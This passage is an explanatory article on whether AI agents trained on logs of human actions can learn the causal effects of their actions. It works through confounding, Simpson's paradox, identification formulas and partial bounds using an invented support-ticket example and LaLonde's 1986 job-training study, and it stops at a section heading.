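# Can agents trained on logged human behaviour learn what their actions cause?

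## What a log of human actions shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as clicking through a website, steering a car, or deciding what happens to a customer's complaint. Developers can let such a program learn by trial and error, but trials take time, and on a road or in a hospital they can injure someone. The alternative is to train it on records of people doing the same work. These records are plentiful and often cheap, but they may leave out people's reasons for choosing their actions. Without those reasons, it can be hard to tell whether an action caused what followed it. Economists ran into this problem long before AI developers did, when they used surveys to estimate whether job training raises earnings.

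A log is a record of situations, the actions people took in them and what followed. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set out to collect one from its own staff. Internal memos described in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) explain the plan: software on the computers of US employees would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, plus occasional snapshots of the screen, to help train agents for office work. The snapshots give the situation and the clicks give the action. Nothing on that list captures the phone call that came before the click. (Meta suspended the programme after a leak inside the company, and at the time of Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) it had not said whether it trained any model on the data.)

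A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. "Escalate every ticket that mentions a refund" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns a screenshot into a probability for each possible click. The people in a log also followed a policy, even if none of them could write it down. This is the logging policy, which reinforcement learning researchers mostly call the "behaviour policy". The developer usually doesn't know it.

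A confounder is something that influences both the action people choose and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls a confounder that the log omits an unmeasured confounder. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. In the first, wealthy patients tend to get a certain treatment because they can afford it, and also tend to stay healthy because they can afford to live well. If the medical records don't mention wealth, a program trained on them will attribute the patients' good health to the treatment. In the second, a human driver brakes on seeing someone about to cross, and the pedestrian enters the narrower view of the car's camera only afterwards. The camera's log therefore shows people appearing in front of the car just after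 the driver brakes, and a program built to avoid collisions could learn from this never to brake.

Some logs contain everything about the task that could have influenced the person's actions. For old Atari games, a log of the screen and sound is probably enough, because players see and hear both and, as Gasse and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine a player using anything else about the machine's internal state.

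The notation distinguishes observing an action from setting it. P(y | x) is the share of cases with outcome y among those where people chose action x. P(y | do(x)) is the share there would be if something external, such as a coin flip or a new policy, set the action to x regardless of what people would have chosen. This second quantity describes the interventional effect, and an agent's developer needs it because the agent, once deployed, sets the action itself.

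Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the recorded person's next action and ignores what happened afterwards. Offline reinforcement learning uses what happened by attaching a reward to each recorded step, a number for how well things went, and looking for the policy with the highest total reward. It learns from a fixed log and never acts during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it therefore can't try actions that nobody took in a given situation, so their consequences remain unknown.

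### An invented example with 1,000 support tickets

In an invented example, a software company's support staff handled 1,000 tickets, half of them hard and half easy. They either dealt with a ticket themselves or escalated it to a senior engineer, and they could usually tell which tickets were hard.

| Tickets | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (500) | 200 of 400 solved (50%) | 30 of 100 solved (30%) |
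| Easy (500) | 95 of 100 solved (95%) | 360 of 400 solved (90%) |
| All (1,000) | 295 of 500 solved (59%) | 390 of 500 solved (78%) |

Escalation raises the solution rate by 20 percentage points on hard tickets and by 5 on easy ones. Yet in the bottom row, the solution rate is 19 points lower for escalated tickets than for the others. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the staff escalated most of the hard tickets, and hard tickets are solved less often whoever handles them.

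If the log includes difficulty, an analyst can average each action's solve rates across difficulty levels, weighting each level by its share of all tickets. This works here because the example assumes staff escalated tickets of equal difficulty effectively at random. Escalating everything would solve 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5% of tickets, and escalating nothing would solve 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%, so escalation adds 12.5 percentage points.

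If the difficulty column is deleted from the log, a clone trained on the rest has nothing to distinguish one ticket from another. Staff escalated 500 of the 1,000 tickets, so the clone escalates half at random. It solves 66.25% of tickets, compared with the staff's 68.5%, because it sends fewer hard tickets to the senior engineers, who make the most difference on those. A second learner, trained to improve on the staff rather than copy them, compares the raw solve rates of 59% for escalated tickets and 78% for the rest. It treats the difference as the effect of escalation, so it never escalates and solves only 60%. Always escalating would have solved 72.5%, if the senior engineers had the time.

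More data of the same kind would not show whether escalation does harm. A million tickets would make the estimates of 59% and 78% more precise, but those two figures fit equally well with a company where all tickets are alike and escalation does harm.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a similarly misleading log from an imaginary clinic, where doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. With the model's one free parameter set to 0.2, treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone got it, and treatment 1 only 20%. In the log, however, 25% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do, because the oldest patients recover on neither treatment. Adding age to the log would not fix this, because each age group received only one treatment, whereas the ticket log has both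 actions in both groups.

Records of people supervising AI could easily mislead in the same way. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the aim was for agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and improve, according to Khaleej Times. But people tend to intervene when a task is already going badly, so interventions, like escalations, would often appear alongside poor outcomes in the log, even if they helped every time.

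### Copying people, predicting effects and doing better

A developer who wants a copy of the support staff doesn't need a record of outcomes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives replicating the expert as the objective of imitation learning, the family of methods that includes cloning. But the copy does need the information the people used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that cloning reproduces the recorded person's results when the learner observes everything that went into the person's choice. If one input is missing, a policy can fit the log perfectly and still perform badly. In the paper's example, drones film motorway traffic from above, capturing positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers watch. The paper reduces this to yes-or-no variables in which the driver always acts correctly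 and scores 1. A policy that exactly matches the driver's recorded frequencies in every recorded situation scores 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

To predict what an action will do, a learner normally needs outcomes and some way to separate the action's effect from the reasons for choosing it. Zhang and colleagues show that such prediction can be possible when copying people's results is not, and vice versa. If people choose an action without regard to anything else that affects the outcome, a learner can reproduce their results by choosing actions with the same frequencies, but it can't find out what those results are if nobody logs them. Prediction without copying can occur when a hidden factor both guides the person's action and affects the outcome, and the action works only through an intermediate step that the log records. The learner can then work out from the log what any of its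 own policies would achieve. In their example, every such policy scores 0.5, while the person, who can respond to the hidden factor, scores 1, so the learner can't match the person even though its predictions are right.

To do better than the people in a log, a policy has to act differently from them somewhere, which is why Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as answering "what if" questions. The log has the least evidence about cases where the policy departs from what people did. Always escalating would solve 40 more tickets than the staff did, 20 of them among the 100 hard tickets they kept and 20 among the 400 easy ones. But the estimated gain on easy tickets depends on the 100 easy tickets that staff did escalate, and a difference of 5 percentage points in a sample that small could be luck. The problem is worse with skilled staff,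 because the more consistently they pick the right action, the fewer examples of other actions their log contains.

Despite these limits, copying can still be the better choice in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions a comparison in which policies trained on human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods did not.

### The parallel with job training

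Economists who want to know whether a training programme raises earnings often have only a survey, which is effectively a log of human actions. It records who enrolled and who didn't, along with their age, schooling and past pay.

| | Job training | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Trainee | Ticket |
| Action | Enrolment | Escalation |
| Outcome | Later earnings | Whether staff solved it |
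| What the record holds | Survey variables | Logged observations |
| What it may omit | Motivation, for instance | Difficulty |

Motivated people may be more likely to enrol in a training programme and also likely to earn more even without it, so a raw comparison would make the programme look more effective than it is. A programme that recruits people in trouble would look less effective than it is, and escalation looks worse than it is for the same reason. The economics is useful for studying AI agents because economists could check their answers. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared estimates of this kind with the result of a randomised experiment, and many were far off.

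The logic applies in full to agents, because the arithmetic is the same whether the rows are trainees or tickets. The errors of survey estimates in job training were measured, but the claim that a policy trained on a support log would have errors as large is an analogy that only experiments on such policies can confirm.

People usually enrol in a programme once, whereas an agent acts many times, and each action changes what it faces next. Its mistakes can therefore compound even without a confounder. Levine and colleagues give the standard result for a clone trained on flawless examples. If it errs at a rate ε in situations like those in the log, and a task takes H steps, the best available upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can take it into situations the log never covered, where more are likely. If experts can also label the right action in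 the situations the clone itself reaches, the bound improves to Hε. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 4 mistakes against 0.2, ignoring a constant. These are worst cases, and many clones do much better, but a low error rate on the log does not guarantee success on the task.

Hidden information makes a sequence of actions even harder to learn from. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes driving policies that begin a turn and keep turning in circles. Human drivers mostly repeat what they did a moment before, so a policy trained to imitate them can fit the log well by repeating the last action. This is harmless only as long as the last action was a good driver's. But a sequence can also supply information missing from the log. A car whose sensors miss a stop sign may still detect that all the other cars are slowing down. The paper shows that a policy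 with access to its own history can sometimes recover the missing information this way, if its training includes practice runs as well as the expert's recordings.

AI developers can also often run randomised trials more easily than researchers who study job training. A randomised trial of job training means turning applicants away and waiting, often for years, to see what everyone earns. The support company could decide by coin flip whether to escalate each of its next 400 tickets. With about 200 tickets in each group and the rates above, escalation would show the better result in more than 99% of such trials, even if nobody knew which tickets were hard. Agents that click through software or play games can run many such trials in a day. Gasse and colleagues point out that an agent replacing a doctor or driver would also learn the true effects of its actions after enough trials of its own,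 but that few people could accept the risk of letting it experiment on patients or in traffic.

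## When theory says a log is enough

A developer who can't let an agent experiment must rely on the log and some knowledge of how people chose their actions. Statisticians have worked out which assumptions about those choices make it possible to estimate the effects of actions from a log. The two main ones are that the log records every reason for people's choices that also affected the outcome, and that people in similar situations sometimes acted differently.

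### Potential outcomes

In the support example, let X be the action (1 for escalating a ticket, 0 for keeping it), Z the recorded variables (here only difficulty), and Y the outcome (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved). Every ticket has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if staff escalate it and Y(0) if they keep it. The log holds only one of these, because staff couldn't do both. The average of Y(1) over all tickets, E[Y(1)], is the solution rate under do(X = 1).

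ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1]

The ATE is the average effect over all tickets, and the ATT is the average effect on the tickets that staff escalated. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, concentrate on the ATT because it makes little sense to ask what a training programme for people with very poor job prospects would do for people with steady, well-paid work. A policy that decides case by case needs the CATT, which is the ATT among cases with given characteristics, such as hard tickets.

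The log's outcomes can be used as potential outcomes only if Y = Y(X), meaning that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the action taken. According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) in *Causal Inference*, this requires that the action mean the same thing in every case and that one case's action not change another's outcome. Escalating all 1,000 tickets could break the second condition by overloading the senior engineers, and a log in which staff escalated half of them would not show this.

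Unconfoundedness is the assumption that X is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) given Z. This means that among tickets of equal difficulty, knowing which ones staff escalated would not help predict how a ticket would have fared under either action. Overlap is the condition that 0 < e(z) < 1 for every z, where e(z) = P(X = 1 | Z = z) is the propensity score. In the ticket example, e(z) is 0.8 for hard tickets and 0.2 for easy ones. Identifying the ATT requires only that X is independent of Y(0) given Z and that e(z) < 1 for every z, because the log already records how escalated tickets fared with escalation.

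Analysts can check in the data whether overlap holds, and can drop cases that have no counterpart (trimming). Unconfoundedness is not directly testable, as Imbens and Xu point out, though placebo tests can cast doubt on it. The two conditions are also in tension. Unconfoundedness becomes more plausible as a log records more of people's reasons, but if the log recorded everything behind each choice, every propensity score would be 0 or 1 and no case would have a counterpart. This is already true of the imaginary clinic of Bareinboim and colleagues, where age alone determines the treatment.

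### Three ways to compute the same effect

With both assumptions in place, the solution rate under universal escalation follows in three steps, where Σz means a sum over difficulty levels:

1. E[Y(1)] = Σz P(z) E[Y(1) | Z = z]. This only splits the tickets by difficulty.
2. E[Y(1)] = Σz P(z) E[Y(1) | X = 1, Z = z]. By unconfoundedness, looking only at escalated tickets changes nothing once difficulty is fixed.
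3. E[Y(1)] = Σz P(z) E[Y | X = 1, Z = z]. For escalated tickets, the recorded outcome is Y(1).

Step 2 fails if staff had a hidden reason for escalating. It also requires overlap. If staff had never escalated an easy ticket, the log would have no solution rate for escalated easy tickets. The last line is the adjustment formula, which Wang and colleagues trace to epidemiological work of 1844. It gave the 72.5% and 60% earlier, so the ATE is +12.5 points.

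For the ATT, the weights come from the escalated tickets, of which 80% were hard. Staff and senior engineers solved 59% of the escalated tickets. Without escalation, the figure would have been 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%, so the ATT is +17 points. It exceeds the ATE because staff mostly escalated the tickets on which senior engineers help most.

Importance weighting reaches the same answer without averaging by group:

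E[Y(1)] = E[1{X = 1} × Y / e(Z)]

Here 1{X = 1} is 1 for escalated tickets and 0 for the rest. Each escalated hard ticket counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each escalated easy one 1/0.2 = 5 times, to make up for the similar tickets that staff kept. The 200 solved hard tickets therefore count as 250 and the 95 solved easy ones as 475, for a total of 725 out of 1,000. The formula divides by zero if a propensity score is zero, and a handful of tickets can determine the result if a score is tiny.

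The doubly robust estimator combines a prediction with a weighted correction of the prediction's errors:

E[Y(1)] = E[m(Z) + 1{X = 1} × (Y − m(Z)) / e(Z)]

The function m(z) predicts the solution rate of escalated tickets with characteristics z. Suppose a poor model predicts 59% for every ticket. It predicts 236 solutions among the escalated hard tickets, where 200 were solved, and 59 among the escalated easy ones, where 95 were solved. With the right weights, the correction is −36 × 1.25 + 36 × 5 = +135 tickets, which raises the estimate from 590 to 725. If the prediction is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each difficulty level, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

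If both models are wrong, say 59% and 0.5 for every ticket, the correction is zero and the answer stays at 59%. Deleting the difficulty column has exactly this result. Both numbers then accurately describe the log, so checking how well the models fit would not reveal the problem. Double robustness protects against a badly chosen model but not against a missing variable.

### What remains when difficulty is missing

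Even then the log rules some things out. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the argument, which the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Split the solution rate under universal escalation into tickets that staff escalated and tickets they kept:

P(Y(1) = 1) = 0.59 × 0.5 + P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0) × 0.5

The log supplies everything except the share of kept tickets that would have been solved with escalation. That share is between 0 and 1, so escalating every ticket would solve between 29.5% and 79.5% of them. By the same reasoning, between 39% and 89% would be solved with no escalation. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the ATE between −59.5 and +40.5 points.

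For a yes-or-no action and outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. More tickets of the same kind would help estimate its two ends more precisely but would not narrow it, because the width comes from outcomes that no log contains. An ordinary confidence interval does shrink as data accumulate, which can make a large log look more conclusive than it is. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, warns that in a big enough study, a tiny amount of hidden confounding can make an effect of zero look overwhelmingly significant.

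A better analysis of the same log would not help either. Elias Bareinboim and co-authors prove why in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort questions into three layers, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl: seeing (what tends to accompany an action), doing (what follows if someone sets the action) and imagining (what would have happened in a particular case if the action had been different). Their causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of a lower layer leaves some question in a higher layer unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

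A log alone never determines the effects of every intervention, because for any process that could have produced it, another process would produce the same log but respond differently to some intervention. In one example, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and the records show no relation between the two. The treatment may do nothing. But the same records would arise if a quarter of patients could recover only with the treatment and never got it, in which case treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

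Such a twin is easy to build for the ticket log. In it, 685 tickets are solvable whoever handles them and 315 are unsolvable. If staff escalated 295 of the solvable tickets and 205 of the unsolvable ones, the log would show the same success rates, 59% for escalated tickets and 78% for the rest, although escalation made no difference to any ticket.

Bareinboim and his co-authors add that causal inference from logs is still possible under the theorem. It requires something besides the log, such as knowledge of how staff decide, to rule out the twins.

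### Limits on hidden influence

Analysts can assume something weaker than unconfoundedness and accept a range as the answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For example, a support manager might assume that senior engineers never fail on a ticket that staff would have solved.

Another option is to cap the hidden influence. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (2017) derives bounds on the assumption that hidden factors move the probability of the action by at most c from what the recorded variables predict. For a yes-or-no outcome, P(Y(1) = 1) then lies between

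P(Y = 1, X = 1) / (P(X = 1) + c) and P(Y = 1, X = 1) / (P(X = 1) − c),

or within the no-assumption limits where those are tighter. Applied to the ticket log without its difficulty column, the different assumptions give these ranges:

| Assumption | Average effect of escalation (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −59.5 to +40.5 |
| Senior engineers never do worse | 0 to +40.5 |
| Hidden influence of at most 30 points | −52.1 to +30.8 |
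| Hidden influence of at most 5 points | −33.0 to −5.4 |
| No hidden influence | −19 |

The true effect is +12.5. Difficulty moved the escalation rate from 50% to 80% or 20%, so the 30-point cap is correct and the range it gives includes the true effect. An analyst who set the cap at 5 points, thinking that generous, would wrongly conclude with some confidence that escalation does harm. In the twin log where escalation has no effect, the hidden factor moves the escalation rate by only 15 points.

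Some findings could be explained away only by a very strong hidden factor. One example in the textbook is a 1958 study in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain away that whole difference, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 10.73 with both smoking and cancer, and at least 20.95 with one of them. The second figure is called the E-value. Escalated tickets went unsolved 41% of the time and the others 22%, a ratio of 1.9, for which the E-value is only 3.1. Both risk ratios for difficulty are well above that, since escalated tickets were four times as likely to be hard, and hard tickets were at least seven times as likely to go unsolved.

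A log doesn't show how strong its hidden factors are, so somebody has to judge. One common approach is to pretend that a recorded variable is missing, measure how strong a confounder it would have been, and assume that the hidden ones are no stronger. The textbook's author knows of no formal justification for this. Sometimes the log contains a noisy trace of the hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of using patients' other illnesses as a stand-in for frailty. The length of a customer's first message might be a similar stand-in for difficulty, but using it requires further assumptions about how the trace relates to the hidden factor.

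### When actions come in sequence

For a task with two actions, let Z₁ be the first recorded situation, X₁ the first action, Z₂ the situation that results, X₂ the second action and Y the final outcome. Sequential unconfoundedness is the assumption that, at every step, people's choice was as good as random among cases with the same recorded history. The statistician James Robins showed in 1986 that the result of setting both actions is then

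E[Y(x₁, x₂)] = Σ E[Y | z₁, x₁, z₂, x₂] × P(z₂ | z₁, x₁) × P(z₁),

where the sum runs over all values of z₁ and z₂. This is the g-formula. To get it, write out the ordinary average of Y in the log as a sum over everything that can happen, and strike out the probabilities with which people chose their actions. The proof repeats step 2 of the earlier derivation once per action, so a hidden reason at any one step is enough to break it.

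The g-formula treats Z₂ differently from Z₁ because the first action can change Z₂. Suppose staff can begin by asking the customer for error logs. The cause of the fault becomes clear 80% of the time if they ask and 40% if they don't. They solve 90% of tickets with a clear cause and 50% of the rest. The g-formula gives a solve rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% for asking and 66% for not asking. An analyst who compared only tickets with equally clear causes would find no difference, because asking helps only by making the cause clearer.

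Using the formula this way requires a model of how situations develop, and simple models can go wrong. Robins and Larry Wasserman showed in 1997 that even ordinary linear models can lead an analyst to find an effect where none exists. Importance weighting avoids modelling the situations. If π is the policy under evaluation, b the logging policy and Hₜ the recorded history up to step t, the expected outcome of π is

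V(π) = E[Y × Πₜ π(Xₜ | Hₜ) / b(Xₜ | Hₜ)],

where Πₜ multiplies the ratios for all steps. Records in which people happened to act as π would have acted count for more. The method fails if π takes actions that people never took in the same situation. It also fails if people had hidden reasons, since the ratios correct only for recorded ones. And because developers seldom know b, they have to estimate it, and small errors multiply along the sequence.

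The doubly robust version works backwards from the last step. It begins with the recorded outcome Y and, at each step, computes

Dₜ = v(Hₜ) + [π(Xₜ | Hₜ) / b(Xₜ | Hₜ)] × (Dₜ₊₁ − q(Hₜ, Xₜ)),

where q predicts the final outcome if π takes over after action Xₜ, and v averages q over the actions π would choose. The mean of D₁ estimates V(π). As *Sequential Double Robustness in Right-Censored Longitudinal Models* (2017) explains, standard doubly robust methods need either the action probabilities to be right at every step or the predictions to be right at every step. A stricter kind of estimator, which the paper calls sequentially doubly robust, lets the analyst be right about one at some steps and about the other elsewhere. Both kinds still assume sequential unconfoundedness.

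Overlap shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, and people agree with it 90% of the time, independently at each step. For 20-step tasks, 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of records match the agent throughout, so a log of 10,000 records would contain around 1,200 usable ones. For 100-step tasks, the share falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 27 in a million, and a log of that size would most likely contain none. Any record that did match would carry a weight of nearly 38,000.

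Learners can avoid this problem by assuming that the current situation contains everything relevant about the past. They then need overlap only for each situation and action, and can piece together a long task from steps in different records. If a ticket's recorded state omits what the customer said on the phone yesterday, the assumption fails, and the omission could easily cause confounding too.

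The influence of hidden variables also accumulates over steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers methods that cap this influence at each step with a number Γ, the largest factor by which a hidden variable can multiply or divide the odds of an action. Γ = 1 means no hidden influence. In the ticket log, difficulty corresponds to Γ = 4, because the odds of escalation are 4 to 1 for hard tickets and 1 to 1 overall. In the 20-step task, each record that matches the agent's actions has a weight of 8.2. With Γ = 2, a record's correct weight could be anywhere from 2.9 to 55.

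These methods use the cap to calculate a range for the policy's value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting the evaluation if the range is narrow and collecting better data if it is wide. A learner can also train for the worst case. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a policy that does best in the least favourable environment compatible with the log, which gives a lower bound on its performance in the real one. That bound may be low, so a developer still has to check whether it is better than leaving the work to people.

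### Matching an expert despite hidden variables

Zhang and colleagues also give a test for whether a learner can match people's results without seeing everything they saw. It uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences. The test is to remove the arrows that leave the action, then look for paths that still connect the action to the outcome. A common cause creates such a path, and holding that cause fixed blocks it. If some set of variables available to the learner blocks every remaining path, the learner can match people's results by choosing each action as often as they did when those variables had the same values. If no set does, no copying rule works for every process that fits the diagram, though the particular numbers in a log sometimes still make it possible to match people's results.

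In the motorway example, the tail lights create a path that nothing in the drone footage can block. If tail lights affected how people drove but had no bearing on the outcome, a learner could ignore them and copy safely. For instance, support staff might escalate more tickets on Fridays. If the weekday has nothing to do with whether a ticket gets solved, leaving it out of the log doesn't make a clone any worse at solving tickets.

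Where the test is met, copying can be much safer than a careless attempt to improve. *On Pearl's Hierarchy* includes a model of doctors who usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that appears only in people with natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Under the doctors' choices, 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive, or 44% overall. Treating nobody would save 40%. A clone that sees the symptom would match the doctors' 44%, while a learner that mistook the gap between treated and untreated patients for the drug's effect would treat everyone and save 25%.

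### Why an agent's own actions are different

Gasse and colleagues use an example with a door, two buttons and a light to show the advantage of a learner acting for itself. Button A opens the door when the light is red, which is 60% of the time, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner watches someone who can see the colour and always presses the right button. In the log of those presses, each button opens the door every time it is pressed. If the learner presses the buttons itself, it finds that A opens the door 60% of the time and B 40%, which are the true effects for anyone who can't see the colour. The learner's choices can't depend on a colour it can't see, so the light is no longer a confounder.

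The learner could also recover the effects from the log if the other person announced the colour before each press. But that person would occasionally have to press the wrong button, or the log would lack overlap.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, call the general condition observation-equivalence, meaning that the policy that produced the data and the policy that learns from it must rely on the same observations. An agent that learns from its own actions usually satisfies this condition because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. They show that, given all the direct causes of an action, P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). The agent still has to try every action sometimes, or it will have nothing to learn from.

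Human logs can meet the condition too. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first trained on games between masters, and in Go the players and the program all see the whole board. An agent's own records can fail to meet it if the agent saves its actions but not all the inputs behind them, or if a human operator takes over for reasons the agent can't see. Even with complete inputs, a program that only imitates can go wrong by drawing false conclusions from its own past actions.

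An agent also doesn't gain the information it lacks by acting for itself. The colour-blind learner ends up with correct beliefs about both buttons but opens the door only 60% of the time, while the person it watched opens it every time.

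## The 1986 test of job-training estimates against an experiment

In the 1970s an American job-training programme used a lottery to decide which applicants got a place. The lottery set the action, whether an applicant was offered training, from outside, as do(x) requires. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), the economist Robert LaLonde used the lottery's results to check the conclusions economists would have drawn from surveys alone.

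The National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to people who had great trouble finding one: women who had long received a welfare benefit called AFDC, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. Trainees worked for 9 to 18 months in crews of three to five and met often with a counsellor. They earned less than they would have in a regular job, but got rises for good work and attendance. In Hartford, some worked at a petrol station and others in a printing shop. The programme cost about $9,100 for each woman on AFDC and $6,800 for each other trainee, in 1982 dollars, which LaLonde uses throughout.

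At ten sites, the organisation running the programme divided 6,616 qualified applicants at random into trainees and a control group that got no help from it. The two groups started out almost identical. In the year before the lottery, for example, the women's average earnings differed by $2. Some people later missed their interviews, which can undo a lottery's work if one group loses more people than the other. Of those due for an interview after 27 months, 72% of trainees and 68% of controls completed it, and LaLonde thought any resulting bias was probably small. His analysis covers 297 trainees and 425 controls among the men, and 600 trainees and 585 controls among the women. (That makes 1,185 women; the total of 1,158 in Imbens and Xu is a slip.)

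In 1979, the women who had been trainees earned $4,670 on average and the controls $3,819, an effect of $851. For men in 1978, the figures were $5,976 and $5,090, an effect of $886. The 95% confidence intervals run from about $250 to $1,450 for women and from about −$50 to $1,820 for men, so the benchmark for men is imprecise. Calónico and Smith (2015), in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*, mention a later study of administrative records that found lasting gains for the women and none for the men.

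The controls' earnings also rose steeply without any training. The men in the control group earned $3,027 in 1975, $2,121 in 1976 and $5,090 in 1978. The fall in trainees' earnings before they enter a programme is called the Ashenfelter dip, after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who described it. People often apply for training after losing a job, and some of them would have recovered anyway. Supported Work's rules made a dip likely, because applicants had to be out of work. An analyst who compared only trainees' earnings before and after would have credited the programme with $2,910 for men, more than three times the experimental effect, and $3,775 for women, more than four times the effect.

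### Replacing the controls with survey respondents

To find the ATT, an analyst needs to know what the trainees would have earned without training, which the lottery supplies through the control group. LaLonde replaced the controls with comparison groups, made up of people from outside the experiment. They came from two national surveys: the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows the same people for years, and the Current Population Survey (CPS), in a version matched to Social Security earnings records. Both calculations use the same trainees, so any difference between the survey-based and experimental estimates, beyond chance, comes from the comparison group and the adjustments made to it. Calónico and Smith call this design a within-study comparison and consider it LaLonde's deepest contribution.

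His largest groups of men were PSID-1, with 2,493 household heads, and CPS-1, with 15,992 men. In 1975 they earned $19,056 and $13,650 on average, against the trainees' $3,066. He therefore also drew smaller groups that looked more like the trainees:

- PSID-2, the 253 men from PSID-1 who weren't working in spring 1976
- PSID-3, the 128 who were working in neither spring 1975 nor spring 1976
- CPS-2, the 1,283 men from CPS-1 who weren't working in March 1976
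- CPS-3, the 305 unemployed men from CPS-1 whose 1975 income was below the poverty line

### What each method assumes

The raw difference is the trainees' average earnings minus the comparison group's. It correctly estimates the effect of training only if the two groups would have earned the same on average without it. With PSID-1 as the comparison group, the difference is −$15,578, which would mean that the programme reduced the men's average earnings by more than twice what they actually earned.

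Regression fits a formula that predicts earnings from age, schooling, race and whether the person had training, and takes the coefficient on training as the effect. This requires unconfoundedness given those few variables and a formula with the right shape. The estimate with PSID-1 improves to −$8,067.

Difference-in-differences compares growth in earnings instead of levels:

(5,976 − 3,066) − (21,542 − 19,056) = 2,910 − 2,486 = $424

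(LaLonde's table has $425.) The subtraction removes any difference between people that changes earnings by the same amount every year, such as a lasting lack of skills. It assumes that, without training, the trainees' earnings would have grown by as many dollars as the comparison group's. That is a strong assumption for such different groups. PSID-1's earnings grew by 13%, and assuming the same percentage growth for the trainees would have put the effect of training at about $2,510. Trainees were also younger, and young people's earnings tend to grow faster. Adjusting the subtraction for age lowers its estimate to −$749.

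The dip is also a problem for difference-in-differences. If trainees had an unusually bad 1975, part of their later growth is recovery, which the method wrongly counts as an effect of training. A fourth method therefore compares trainees with people who earned equally little in 1975. It works if bad luck accounts for the dip and nothing unrecorded affects both enrolment and later earnings. Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995), in *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past*, explain why an analyst can't be sure of this. Earnings from before the dip are a good guide to future earnings if the dip is temporary, but a poor one if it reflects a lasting loss, such as skills that employers no longer want. Most groups of trainees probably include people with each kind of dip, in unknown proportions.

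LaLonde's fullest regression adds all his remaining variables, including marital status, number of children, city residence and employment in 1976. Calónico and Smith object to including 1976 employment because some people entered the experiment early that year. The lottery could have affected whether those people worked in 1976, so holding employment constant could remove part of the training's effect.

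The men's results, in dollars a year, are:

| Comparison group | Raw difference | Regression | Difference-in-differences | Same, with age | 1975 earnings held constant | Same, with age, schooling and race | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real controls | 886 | 798 | 847 | 856 | 897 | 802 | 662 |
| PSID-1 | −15,578 | −8,067 | 425 | −749 | −2,380 | −2,119 | −1,228 |
| PSID-2 | −4,020 | −3,482 | 484 | −650 | −1,364 | −1,694 | −792 |
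| PSID-3 | 697 | −509 | 242 | −1,325 | 629 | −552 | 397 |
| CPS-1 | −8,870 | −4,416 | 1,714 | 195 | −1,543 | −1,102 | −805 |
| CPS-2 | −4,095 | −1,675 | 226 | −488 | −1,850 | −782 | −319 |
| CPS-3 | −1,300 | 224 | −1,637 | −1,388 | −1,396 | 17 | 1,466 |

With the experiment's own control group, the choice of method hardly matters. Of the 42 estimates for men that use survey groups instead, 30 are negative and only five are within $500 of the experimental estimate of $886. Chance could explain some of the smaller errors, since estimates from the smallest groups have standard errors of around $1,000, but it can't explain the large ones. The estimates for women are generally closer to the experimental result, and they tend to be too high, while those for men tend to be too low.

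### The two-step selection model

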